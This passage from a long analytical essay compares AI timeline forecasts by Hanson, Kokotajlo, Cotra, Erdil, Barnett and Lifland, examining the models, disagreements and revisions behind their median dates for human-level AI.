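Extrapolating in calendar years has a deeper problem. The computation available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's first survey. If progress depends on that growth continuing, 372 years amounts to 18.6 more periods of thousandfold growth, which multiplies computation by about 10⁵⁶. Critics who did a version of this calculation found that it required vastly more computation than evolution used to produce human beings, and took that as a refutation of the method. They think it more likely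 that the last part of the progress will come much faster. A dollar growing at 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, but only 24 more to become ten billion. A straight-line extrapolation from the first billion would put ten billion more than 2,000 years after the first dollar.

The critics sent Hanson a draft and got no response. His defenders could say that computation isn't the bottleneck, and that researchers wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited hardware. But that defence doesn't fit well with Hanson's own suggestion that better hardware is what lets researchers find better algorithms. Kokotajlo gives Hanson's method little weight.

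### A median of 2150

When a magazine asked Hanson about artificial general intelligence, he gave a median estimate of about 2150. The article is undated, but he mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as being in the news, which places it in the early 2020s. He stressed that his uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, which means not before the early 2050s, and he offered to bet on it.

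His reason this time was economic. Far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. AI's share of income had long been tiny and was rising very slowly, and Hanson wrote that the time to worry about AI displacing people would be when that share was high.

He also thought the first human-level machine intelligence was slightly more likely to be a brain emulation than a system based on language models. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. His date therefore covers both technologies, and progress in language models bears directly on only one.

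These statements date from 2012 to about 2023. Hanson's 2150 forecast therefore predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a judgement on that progress.

### Has progress falsified the subfield estimates?

Around 2023, a forum commenter compared the oldest answers in Hanson's survey with what AI could do by then. Mitchell had reported 5% progress in analogical reasoning. The commenter gave an OpenAI language model ten letter-string puzzles, a well-known test from her work, and it got nine right. Its one mistake was in applying "a becomes ab" to the letter z, where it answered "zb" and the commenter expected "zy". In language processing, Cardie had reported 20% progress in twenty years. The commenter thought the following ten years had brought much more than another 20%, since it was becoming hard to write down a language task on which AI was worse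 than people.

Ten puzzles are too few to measure progress across a field, and the commenter admitted to having no good measure for robotic grasping or computer-assisted training. But the objection is strong for language. Cardie's answer implies human-level ability in about 2093, and Kautz's in about 2196. Progress since they answered has clearly been faster than either date allows. The method forecasts each subfield at a constant pace, and it has failed where people can most easily check it. A defender can still point to robotics and the other slow fields, since Hanson thinks a broadly capable AI needs most subfields, not just the fastest.

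Hanson comes closest to a reply when he compares the current AI boom with earlier ones. In 2019, he told AI Impacts that impressive demonstrations had also set off waves of interest in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and that he saw no sign that the current wave was different. This is a modest reason for doubt. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude method, gives something that has never happened in n attempts a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. After three failed booms, that is a 20% chance that the fourth succeeds, which is hard to reconcile with being pretty sure it will fail.

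His economic indicator is a better test, because he chose it himself and anyone can track it. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported that the revenue of the AI company Anthropic was growing at an annualised 8,400%. That is a fast rise, so one of Hanson's grounds for expecting a long wait has gone. But he said to worry once AI's share of the world economy was high, and it is still small. The world economy is worth more than $100 trillion a year, so an AI company with annual revenue of $100 billion would account for less than 0.1% of it.

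### What he shares with his opponents

Hanson's forecast is radical despite his long timelines. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. He expects it to double every few months, or even faster, once renting human-level AI costs no more than hiring human workers.

Hanson argues that a typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything needed to build and run more factories, the economy could double in that time. But factories need human workers, and people take decades to double in number. AI workers would remove that limit, since factories could make them too. Hanson concedes that energy or raw materials might eventually run short, but thinks the economy could grow a great deal before then.

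If the economy doubled every three months, it would double twenty times in five years and grow about a millionfold. At today's pace, twenty doublings would take 300 years. This is roughly what Hanson means when he says the world would change more in those five years than in the previous 300.

The same reasoning affects his timelines, because he sometimes measures the distance to human-level AI in economic doublings. On his figures, AI that doesn't copy a brain needs about twenty more doublings, or three centuries at today's growth rate. If brain emulations arrive halfway through and the economy then doubles every month, the remaining ten doublings take ten months, which cuts the forecast almost in half. Forecasters with short timelines expect AI itself to provide the speed-up, by automating AI research long before it can do everything a person can.

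Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky that human-level AI is possible and that it would transform the world very quickly. They disagree about when it will come and whether the growth would come from one project or the whole economy. Someone who doubts that any economy could double in months disagrees with both. If that doubt is right, Hanson and his opponents share an error, even though their predicted dates are a century apart.

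His dissent on takeoff also sets him apart less than it once did. He noted in 2019 that more people had been distancing themselves from foom. When he described foom as the main AI fear in his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, a reader commented that many of the popular fears involve a slow takeoff.

### Does Hanson count as one of them?

If Hanson belongs to the community, its forecasts look far more varied. The 2023 medians of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil (4, 13 and 40 years) have a variance of 234. Adding Hanson at 127 years, the time from 2023 to 2150, raises it to about 2,360. The exact figure means little because the four don't all use the same milestone, but Hanson accounts for most of the spread.

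Hanson's ties qualify him as a rationalist-linked forecaster. He shared a blog with Yudkowsky, was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and has argued with the community's leading figures for years. But their exchange about AI risk had lapsed by 2022. Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, says that he was part of the conversation when it was just starting but seems to be "no longer part of it", because nobody in it had engaged him on the subject for years. The forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* says instead that Hanson had been quiet since the foom debate.

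Hanson's background makes him an outlier, but it also makes it doubtful that he belongs to the community. He did AI research in the 1980s, before LessWrong existed. He argues from the economics of innovation and the history of earlier booms, while most of his opponents argue from what current AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. This is a good reason to expect his errors to differ from theirs. But it also means that his forecast is weak evidence about what people come to believe by reading LessWrong or working for organisations that effective altruists fund. A critic can say that the community shares a worldview, and that Hanson formed his elsewhere and kept it.

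It would be unfair to stop counting Hanson as a member simply because he disagrees, since excluding every dissenter would make it impossible to show that members differ. Membership has to be judged by ties to the community, and Hanson's were strong in 2008 but, by his own account, weak by 2022. He is therefore good evidence that the early community accepted a prominent sceptic, but he tells us little about how varied its forecasts are now.

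His arguments don't seem to have much influence on the community's current forecasts either. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2045 or never. To justify allowing for very late dates, he mentions Narayanan and Kapoor, the "AI as a normal technology" team, but not Hanson. Narayanan and Kapoor are the same outsiders who suspect AI forecasters of sharing biases.

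A researcher at the AI safety group Convergence Analysis found Hanson while looking for sceptics to include in her 2024 review of timeline predictions. She was new to the field and had started by looking up what well-known people had predicted. Their predictions leaned heavily towards short timelines, and she suspected this was because newcomers first hear about the people most worried about AI arriving soon. Her final list has thirteen people, ten of whom gave or suggested dates within about forty years. Of the other three, Hanson, Melanie Mitchell and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, only Hanson had given even a rough number.

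She was right to correct the sample, and she said openly that she had included Hanson to represent the other side. But a reader who saw only the finished list might conclude from its range, a few years to over a century, that the forecasters she first came across disagreed widely, when in fact she added Hanson because they didn't. A commenter on the review said that effective altruists and rationalists are also much more likely than sceptics to state their predictions as numbers. A list of numerical forecasts will therefore tend to leave sceptics out, even if its compiler has no preference for short timelines.

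Someone who only wants a good estimate of when AI will arrive doesn't need to settle whether Hanson is a rationalist, a former one or an outsider. His forecast is worth considering if his errors differ from the others' as much as his methods do. But it also has to be reasonably accurate, and the subfield survey behind it has been a poor guide to progress in language.

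## Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in 2023: 4, 13 and 40 years

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil answered the same question in 2023, whereas Hanson and his opponents often forecast different milestones by different methods. The three gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years, then spent three hours trying to find out why they differed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, hosted the written dialogue and published it there as *AI Timelines*. At the time, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Erdil at Epoch AI.

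The question was when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely, whether or not employers would use them.

Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177. He distrusted predictions that this would take only ten or twenty years, but his own date also assumes fast growth, about 4.6% a year for 154 years. At 2% a year, roughly the rate of recent decades, the same rise would take about 350 years.

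### The model behind two of the forecasts

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from the compute-centric model in Cotra's 2020 report, which used the human brain to estimate how much training computation AI would need. The model treated better algorithms as extra computation, so an algorithm that halved the computation needed counted as a doubling of "effective compute".

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended this into a takeoff model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he estimated the computation required in the same way, but divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks that AI could gradually take over. In his model, AI therefore speeds up its own development before it can do everything a person can, and the forecast date moves earlier.

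Kokotajlo called this the best current model, and he had considered the alternatives himself. In 2020 he compared about half a dozen approaches, including surveys of AI scientists, extrapolations of world output, stock prices and Hanson's survey of subfields. The more he thought about the others, the worse they seemed, and he gave them little weight.

### Why Kokotajlo and Cotra were nine years apart

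Kokotajlo thought that training AI would take at most a hundredth of the computation Cotra expected. One of his reasons concerned how long an AI must wait to learn whether it has succeeded. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback within a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. If AI has to learn long tasks mostly by practising them from start to finish, training requires an enormous amount of computation.

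Kokotajlo expected nearly all training to consist of predicting what comes next, with a small number of long tasks at the end. He suggested 100 trillion short items and 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If each short item counts as one second, each part comes to 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so the long tasks only double the total. If all 100 trillion items lasted a million seconds, the total would be a million times that of the short items alone.

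By 2023 Cotra had largely come to accept this view, but she still expected AI to need more scale and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did. One reason was that models were weak at in-context learning, which means picking up something new from the material in a prompt. Cotra pointed out that GPT-3, which people had praised for learning to translate into French from a few examples, already knew both languages and had learned only which task the user wanted. She also worried that language models behaved erratically on unusual inputs.

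Kokotajlo didn't think it would take ten years, or ten thousand times more training computation, to get from GPT-4 to an AI that could work as a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. Cotra replied that ten thousand times more seemed about right to her, because it was less than two GPT generations. Both thought they agreed qualitatively but disagreed about the numbers.

They also disagreed about practical delays. Cotra said the AI products of 2023 were about as good as those she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted he had overestimated how eagerly companies would take the fastest route to AGI, but he thought this mistake made a difference of only a few years. He also expected AI companies to use AI systems as engineers long before the rest of the economy did, and Cotra agreed.

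Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo had made little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would multiply the expected wait, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extrapolate a trend. Nobody, for example, halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for delays. This is a good defence of trend-based forecasts, but Kokotajlo conceded that the shortest scenarios rely more on imagined steps. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, and said he had doubled the wait to get 2027.

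Finally, Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how far AI would advance while companies could scale up just by spending more. In 2023, companies could still train much larger models by spending more on available chips. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, companies would also need more data centres and chip factories, which take time to build. She gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs would arrive before companies reached that point, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

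Because progress is quick before that point and slower after it, a small difference in the computation required can move a median by many years, so the forecasters' medians make their disagreement look larger than it was. Cotra described the choice between 25% and 50% for Kokotajlo's scenario as "literally one bit of evidence". (It is about 1.6 bits, because moving from odds of 1:3 to even odds takes a factor of three.)

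### Erdil's doubts

Erdil gave two main reasons for a longer wait. One was AI's weakness at transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a very different setting. Cotra's example was that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies. Neither she nor Erdil expected AI to get much better at this within a few years. Erdil thought that without it, AI would have strange weaknesses that kept it from replacing people throughout the economy. He cited reports that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses, though he hadn't checked them.

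Cotra thought AI could transform research even if it couldn't transfer skills to new tasks as well as humans do. She compared the AI engineers she expected to grizzly bears, which have an instinct for catching salmon but would be hopeless at learning to hunt antelope. Similarly, an AI trained intensively on coding and AI research could speed up that research even if it was bad at learning unrelated tasks. Kokotajlo agreed. Cotra and Erdil made the same prediction about transfer but drew very different conclusions from it.

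Erdil's other reason was a general distrust of arguments for extraordinary conclusions. He said one can tell a compelling story for a thousandfold rise in energy use and another against it, and that he found it hard to judge how much to believe either. Kokotajlo replied that the strangeness of a conclusion is a worse guide to whether it is true than models and debates between people who disagree.

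Erdil also distrusted his own reasoning. He had accepted an upper limit in Cotra's report based on the computation evolution used to produce humans. He later realised that the argument ignored a selection effect, because people can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve only on a planet where it did. The correction hardly mattered when he worked out the details, but he took his initial oversight as a warning that he might be missing something else.

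Erdil and Cotra even disagreed about how well a past forecast had held up. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Cotra thought Moravec was "looking super good", because forecasters who focused on computation had come closest to predicting when AI would get interesting. Erdil pointed out that if human-level AI arrived around 2037, as he took Cotra to expect, Moravec would have been wrong by a factor of about two. Moravec himself moved his date to 2040 in 1999.

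### A 50% weight on the model

Erdil's uncertainty about Davidson's model explains much of the gap. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years later, he would think the model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he accepted the model, he said, he would probably agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If it was wrong in important ways, he expected AGI to take much longer, because he saw no other clear path to it.

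One can therefore write his forecast as a mixture:

chance by year t = 0.5 × chance if the framework holds + 0.5 × chance if it fails

The dialogue doesn't give either distribution in full, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose Cotra's distribution gives an 80% chance by year 40, which is probably close because she gave about 15% to a world at least as slow as the one Erdil described. The half of Erdil's forecast in which the framework holds then contributes 0.5 × 80% = 40 percentage points by year 40. His median is 40 years, so the other half must contribute only 10 points, which means a 20% chance by year 40 if the framework fails.

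The same illustration shows how much depends on the weight. Erdil also gave a one-in-three chance that AI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Two bell curves on a logarithmic scale of years come close to all these figures. One has a median of 13 years and applies if the framework holds; the other has a median of 124 years and applies if it fails. Changing only the weight between them gives these results:

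| Weight on the framework | Median wait |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 13 years |
| 90% | 15 years |
| 75% | 21 years |
| 50% | 40 years |
| 25% | 78 years |
| 0% | 124 years |

A forecaster who moved from 50% to 75% confidence in the model would cut the median almost in half.

A critic can use this to argue that the three forecasts were less diverse than they looked. Two came from one model with different inputs. Erdil, who had been working on newer versions of that model, gave it half the weight in the third. If he had accepted the model and given Cotra's median, the forecasts would have been 4, 13 and 13 years, and their variance would have fallen from 234 to 18.

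A defender can answer that the weight differs from the other inputs because it reflects how far a forecaster trusts the model, which is what people with different frameworks disagree about. Erdil thought this model had an even chance of missing something important. His doubt also makes an average of the three forecasts safer, because his forecast moves the average in the right direction if the framework fails and AI takes much longer.

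Both are right about something, but Erdil's doubt adds less than a rival model would. When Kokotajlo asked him to justify a median around 2065, he said he was "essentially just expressing the betting odds" he would accept on intuition. His forecast is a reason to think the shared model might be wrong, but it gives little independent evidence about when AI would arrive if the model is wrong. He also allowed mainly for AGI arriving later than the model predicts. He mentioned that large advances in software might provide another path to AGI, but found this much less compelling. If such an advance made AGI possible with far less computation, the half of his forecast meant to allow for the model's failure would make the forecast less accurate.

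Even so, the three distributions overlap a good deal. *Broad Timelines* notes that they have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and suggests that mixing them would be a reasonable approach.

### Which milestones would change their minds?

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario. For each stage, he asked how likely each forecaster would consider AGI by 2027 if the events up to that stage had happened. He later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median.

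| Stage | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1, early 2024 | A company releases a model better than GPT-4 that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2, mid-2024 | The model becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3, early 2025 | A larger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
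| 4, mid-2025 | Millions treat AI as a coworker, and it roughly doubles the productivity of AI researchers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5, early 2026 | AI does basically all the work of AI research while people watch | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6, mid-2026 | Superintelligent AI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's probability rises fairly steadily, because she found the whole story plausible and mainly doubted that it would happen so fast. Erdil's stays low until stage 5, then jumps from 30% to 95%.

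That jump depends on how one interprets the stage. Erdil took it to mean that AI could do almost all the work of running an AI company, which he thought was practically AGI. If AI could automate only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. Cotra thought AI could automate the research well before it could do everything else. So they still disagreed about transfer, even though their forecasts seemed to converge at this milestone.

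Cotra also proposed a direct test of transfer, which was to train an AI to learn new video games using only a few genres, and then give it a first-person shooter. Erdil said he would move substantially towards her view if the AI became decent at the game after the equivalent of an hour's practice.

In a later comment, Kokotajlo described a possible bet with Erdil. Kokotajlo has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He expected AI assistants to be able to build and run most of his experiments within four years, while Erdil, by Kokotajlo's account, thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. Kokotajlo could test this prediction by trying to use the assistants, whereas Erdil thought the stages in the scenario were too vague to judge.

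### What has happened since

Progress has been faster than in the world Erdil described as typical of his forecast. He thought AI might win an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in five years, and it took less than two. He also thought a single AI company might have revenue of around $30 billion a year in ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached that rate by December 2025. But he expected both to happen while AI still could not replace most workers, so neither refutes his main claim.

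Kokotajlo's scenario, on the other hand, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), he estimated that AI was roughly doubling the speed of coding. The scenario had AI doubling researchers' productivity about a year earlier. Stage 5 had not arrived by January 2026 either. That month, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that if a leading company fired all its technical staff and left AI to do the research, progress would basically stop.

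Judging by the same post, AI had not yet passed a test like the one Cotra proposed for transfer. She thought AI couldn't play a game as hard as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training, but gave about an 80% chance that it would be able to by the end of 2026. Models released since January may have changed that.

The experiments Kokotajlo wanted to run are closer to being possible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, using AI to complete parts of straightforward research projects that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The AI's main weakness was poor judgement, and Kokotajlo planned to supply the judgement himself. But Greenblatt built his own software to direct the AI, so his success doesn't show that someone who can't code could do the same.

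AI has not yet replaced 99% of remote jobs, and the evidence on practical delays is mixed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that AI models matched industry experts on a benchmark of realistic job tasks soon after the benchmark's release, yet the economic effects remained small. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the tasks AI can do inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. This fits Cotra's 2023 explanation that "reality has a lot of detail".

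### Where Cotra stands in 2026

By early 2025, Cotra had moved substantially towards Kokotajlo. In a comment on the dialogue, she said that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. She now deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, because they had more practical experience with the systems. She still found AI agents useless in her own work and life, and couldn't tell whether this was a warning sign. She largely relied on the view of her "local social circle" that it wasn't. Her change of mind was therefore partly a response to evidence and partly deference, which makes forecasts less independent.

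Cotra has since joined METR. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that a new Anthropic model succeeded half the time at tasks of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Cotra then wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the task length would pass 100 hours by December.

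Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years. She wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that ruled it out soon. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary of Greenblatt's post, puts her date for "AI research parity" at early 2030. Parity is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Her 2023 median was for AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, which is a higher bar, so the difference between the two dates doesn't show how far her forecast has moved.

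METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic had set its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at two years of progress in one year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

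Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their timelines after reading METR's findings. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Forecasters who revised their dates because of that estimate were therefore all relying on the same METR team's judgement.

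## Timelines at Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, spent about four hours on its podcast debating when AI would transform the economy. Erdil had the longest timelines at the institute, and Barnett thought his own might be the shortest.

In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) compared their estimates of when the American or world economy would grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, or 2060. He guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20 years, but Barnett said 10 to 15, or 2035 to 2040. Their estimates were therefore 20 to 25 years apart, although they worked at the same institute with the same data.

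Annual growth of 5% is fast for a rich country but not explosive, since the economy would take 14 years to double. Epoch AI has also used a threshold of 30%, at which the economy would double in under three years. Barnett was less sure about the 30% threshold. He said that even a system as good as humans at everything, and fairly cheap to run, might not produce such growth.

### What divided Erdil and Barnett

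Their main disagreement was about agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, noticing mistakes and changing course. Both saw that AI could already do difficult mathematics and write complex code, yet got stuck on routine tasks such as using a website. Barnett thought AI might overcome this in a few years. Erdil thought the problem was more fundamental, partly because he knew of no trend in general agency that could be extrapolated the way coding contest scores can.

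Erdil's examples included two puzzles by Colin Fraser in which an AI searches computer files for a password. In the first, exactly one of 16 numbered files contains the password, and if any file is empty, so are all those with lower numbers. The password must be in the last file, because if that one were empty, they all would be. The AI models of early 2025 opened files more or less at random. In the second, the password is in one of ten files, finding it pays $3, and opening a file costs $1. Searching until the password is found takes 5.5 attempts on average, for an average loss of $2.50, but the models searched anyway. Erdil thought these failures revealing because the puzzles need very little knowledge or memory. They are weak evidence about later models, however.

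Barnett argued that AI had mastered games, language and mathematics within about a decade, leaving perhaps one or two large domains. Erdil replied that the computation used in AI had grown by nine orders of magnitude over that decade. If it grew by only three more by 2030, AI would master one more domain at the same rate of progress per order of magnitude, and that domain might not be agency. He also expected new obstacles to appear once AI overcame the known ones, as had happened before.

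Barnett also asked why Erdil, who had repeatedly shortened his timelines, didn't shorten them all the way to 10 or 15 years. For the question about remote jobs that he had answered in 2023, Erdil had already shortened his estimate from 40 years to about 30, because AI companies' revenue and AI's mathematical ability had grown faster than he expected. But progress in agency had not surprised him, so he saw no reason to shorten it further.

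Erdil's personal forecast also differed greatly from the output of GATE, Epoch AI's compute-centric model of automation. He was the first author of the GATE paper, and the institute announced the model a week before the podcast. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That is about twenty years before Erdil's own date for remote jobs, so he differed from his model almost as much as from Barnett. As in 2023, much of his dissent was doubt that a compute-centric model includes everything that matters.

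### The departure to Mechanize

In April 2025, Erdil and Barnett left Epoch AI with Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, to start Mechanize, which builds simulated work environments for training AI and aims to automate all work. Many people concerned about AI risk were angry. They had valued Epoch AI as a source of evidence for people trying to make AI safer, and some complained that its research had ended up helping to speed up AI development.

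One proposed remedy was for organisations in the community to hire forecasters who are committed to its aims, since an organisation founded to reduce a risk has an interest in what its staff do next. But the two men who left for Mechanize were at or near opposite ends of Epoch AI's range of timelines. They shared a favourable view of automation and a low opinion of the case for AI doom, which they later attacked together in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A test of commitment might have excluded both of them and so removed much of the disagreement about timelines within Epoch AI.

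Such a test can also shift a group's forecasts without changing anyone's mind. Suppose an organisation is choosing from ten forecasters, five of whom expect AGI within ten years. Four of those five are committed to reducing AI risk, but only two of the others are, since people who think a danger is remote have less reason to devote their careers to it. If the organisation hires only the six committed forecasters, the share who expect AGI within ten years rises from half to two-thirds. This is the selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor described, except that here the employer would be selecting deliberately.

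Committed forecasters can still disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project both work full-time on AI risk, but they have never agreed on a date for AGI.

### How Lifland came to expect AGI sooner

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects the median AGI forecasts the two have given over the years. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some of the older forecasts are for slightly different milestones, such as transformative AI in Lifland's 2021 forecast.

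| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

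Between 2021 and April 2025 the gap shrank from 31 years to 3, almost entirely because Lifland changed his forecast. In 2021 he made a version of the homogeneity critique himself. He discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those with short timelines. In 2022 he shortened his timeline by ten years after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. By January 2024 he had shortened it by another twelve, probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than he expected, and perhaps because Cotra had shortened her timelines. He doesn't remember exactly why he changed his forecast again in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Early that year he had begun working with Kokotajlo on what became *AI 2027*.

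Evidence, deference and the company he kept all contributed to the change in Lifland's forecasts. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and by January 2026 he gave AGI more than a 50% chance by then. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, at most one in five of those forecasts can later reach 50%, because half of the ones that reach 50% must come true and only a tenth of the whole set will. By this rough check, a change as large as Lifland's is fairly unusual for someone who was well calibrated at the start. He may have set his probability too low in 2021, or he may have yielded too much to his colleagues later, and we can't tell which from these figures.

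Kokotajlo and Lifland moved toward each other's forecasts. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, had developed about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. This went against the general mood, as Wiblin (2026) recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models had made short timelines popular in early 2025 and that opinion swung back later that year. Lifland meanwhile moved from 2032 to 2031, because two versions of the team's timelines model gave earlier dates than his.

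*AI 2027* kept its timeline when Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, not the median.

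### One model behind both forecasts

Kokotajlo's original reason for expecting AGI in 2027 was close to Erdil's reason for not expecting it, since both thought agency was the main thing missing. Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at almost everything except long tasks requiring agency. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude might be enough. If the real obstacle is something else, such as continual learning, both men made the same mistake despite the thirty years between their dates.

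The team later found a measure it could extrapolate in METR's estimates of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The AI Futures Project extrapolates this trend to an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates how long the remaining steps to AGI will take. Lifland says the project starts with coding because automated AI research could make everything after it happen quickly, which is a strong reason.

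In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. It attributes the change less to new evidence about AI than to better modelling, mainly of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. The two forecasters' AGI medians had moved later over the same months, Kokotajlo's by almost three years and Lifland's by about four. If the correction was right, a mistake in one shared calculation had affected both forecasts, which is the kind of shared error the critics have in mind.

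Lifland had partly protected himself. In April 2025 he gave 2030 for a slightly stronger coding milestone, where the model's output was December 2028, because he suspected that the model contained unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo, on the other hand, followed the new model against his own intuition that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. (Several newspapers made the revision look bigger than it was. They compared the single most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with a median in the new one.)

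The new model also helps explain why Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed. With Lifland's settings, it gave late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. Only about one year of the gap therefore came from their different settings, while Lifland's adjustment added about a year and a half. Like Erdil, Lifland expects later dates partly because he trusts the model less.

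Their shared model is very sensitive to one judgement. If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, it grows exponentially. Lifland thinks doublings will become easier, since an AI that can do a hundred-year task needs few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one. He also argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the time horizon infinite. An ordinary exponential trend never gets there, but one whose doublings keep getting shorter by a fixed proportion does. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one takes 90% as long as the last, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. At 99%, they take 400 months. (The actual model counts doublings against effective compute, not months.)

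Lifland gave this speeding-up a 45% chance in the original forecast, the same as plain exponential growth, and about 90% in the new one. A METR researcher who studied the model complains in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this one setting could move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year shift is much larger than the roughly two years that separate Kokotajlo's forecast from Lifland's.

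### The April 2026 revision

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 (the December post had said mid-2032) to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts them near mid-2029 and mid-2033, respectively. The gap between their automated coder forecasts narrowed from somewhat over two years to about two.

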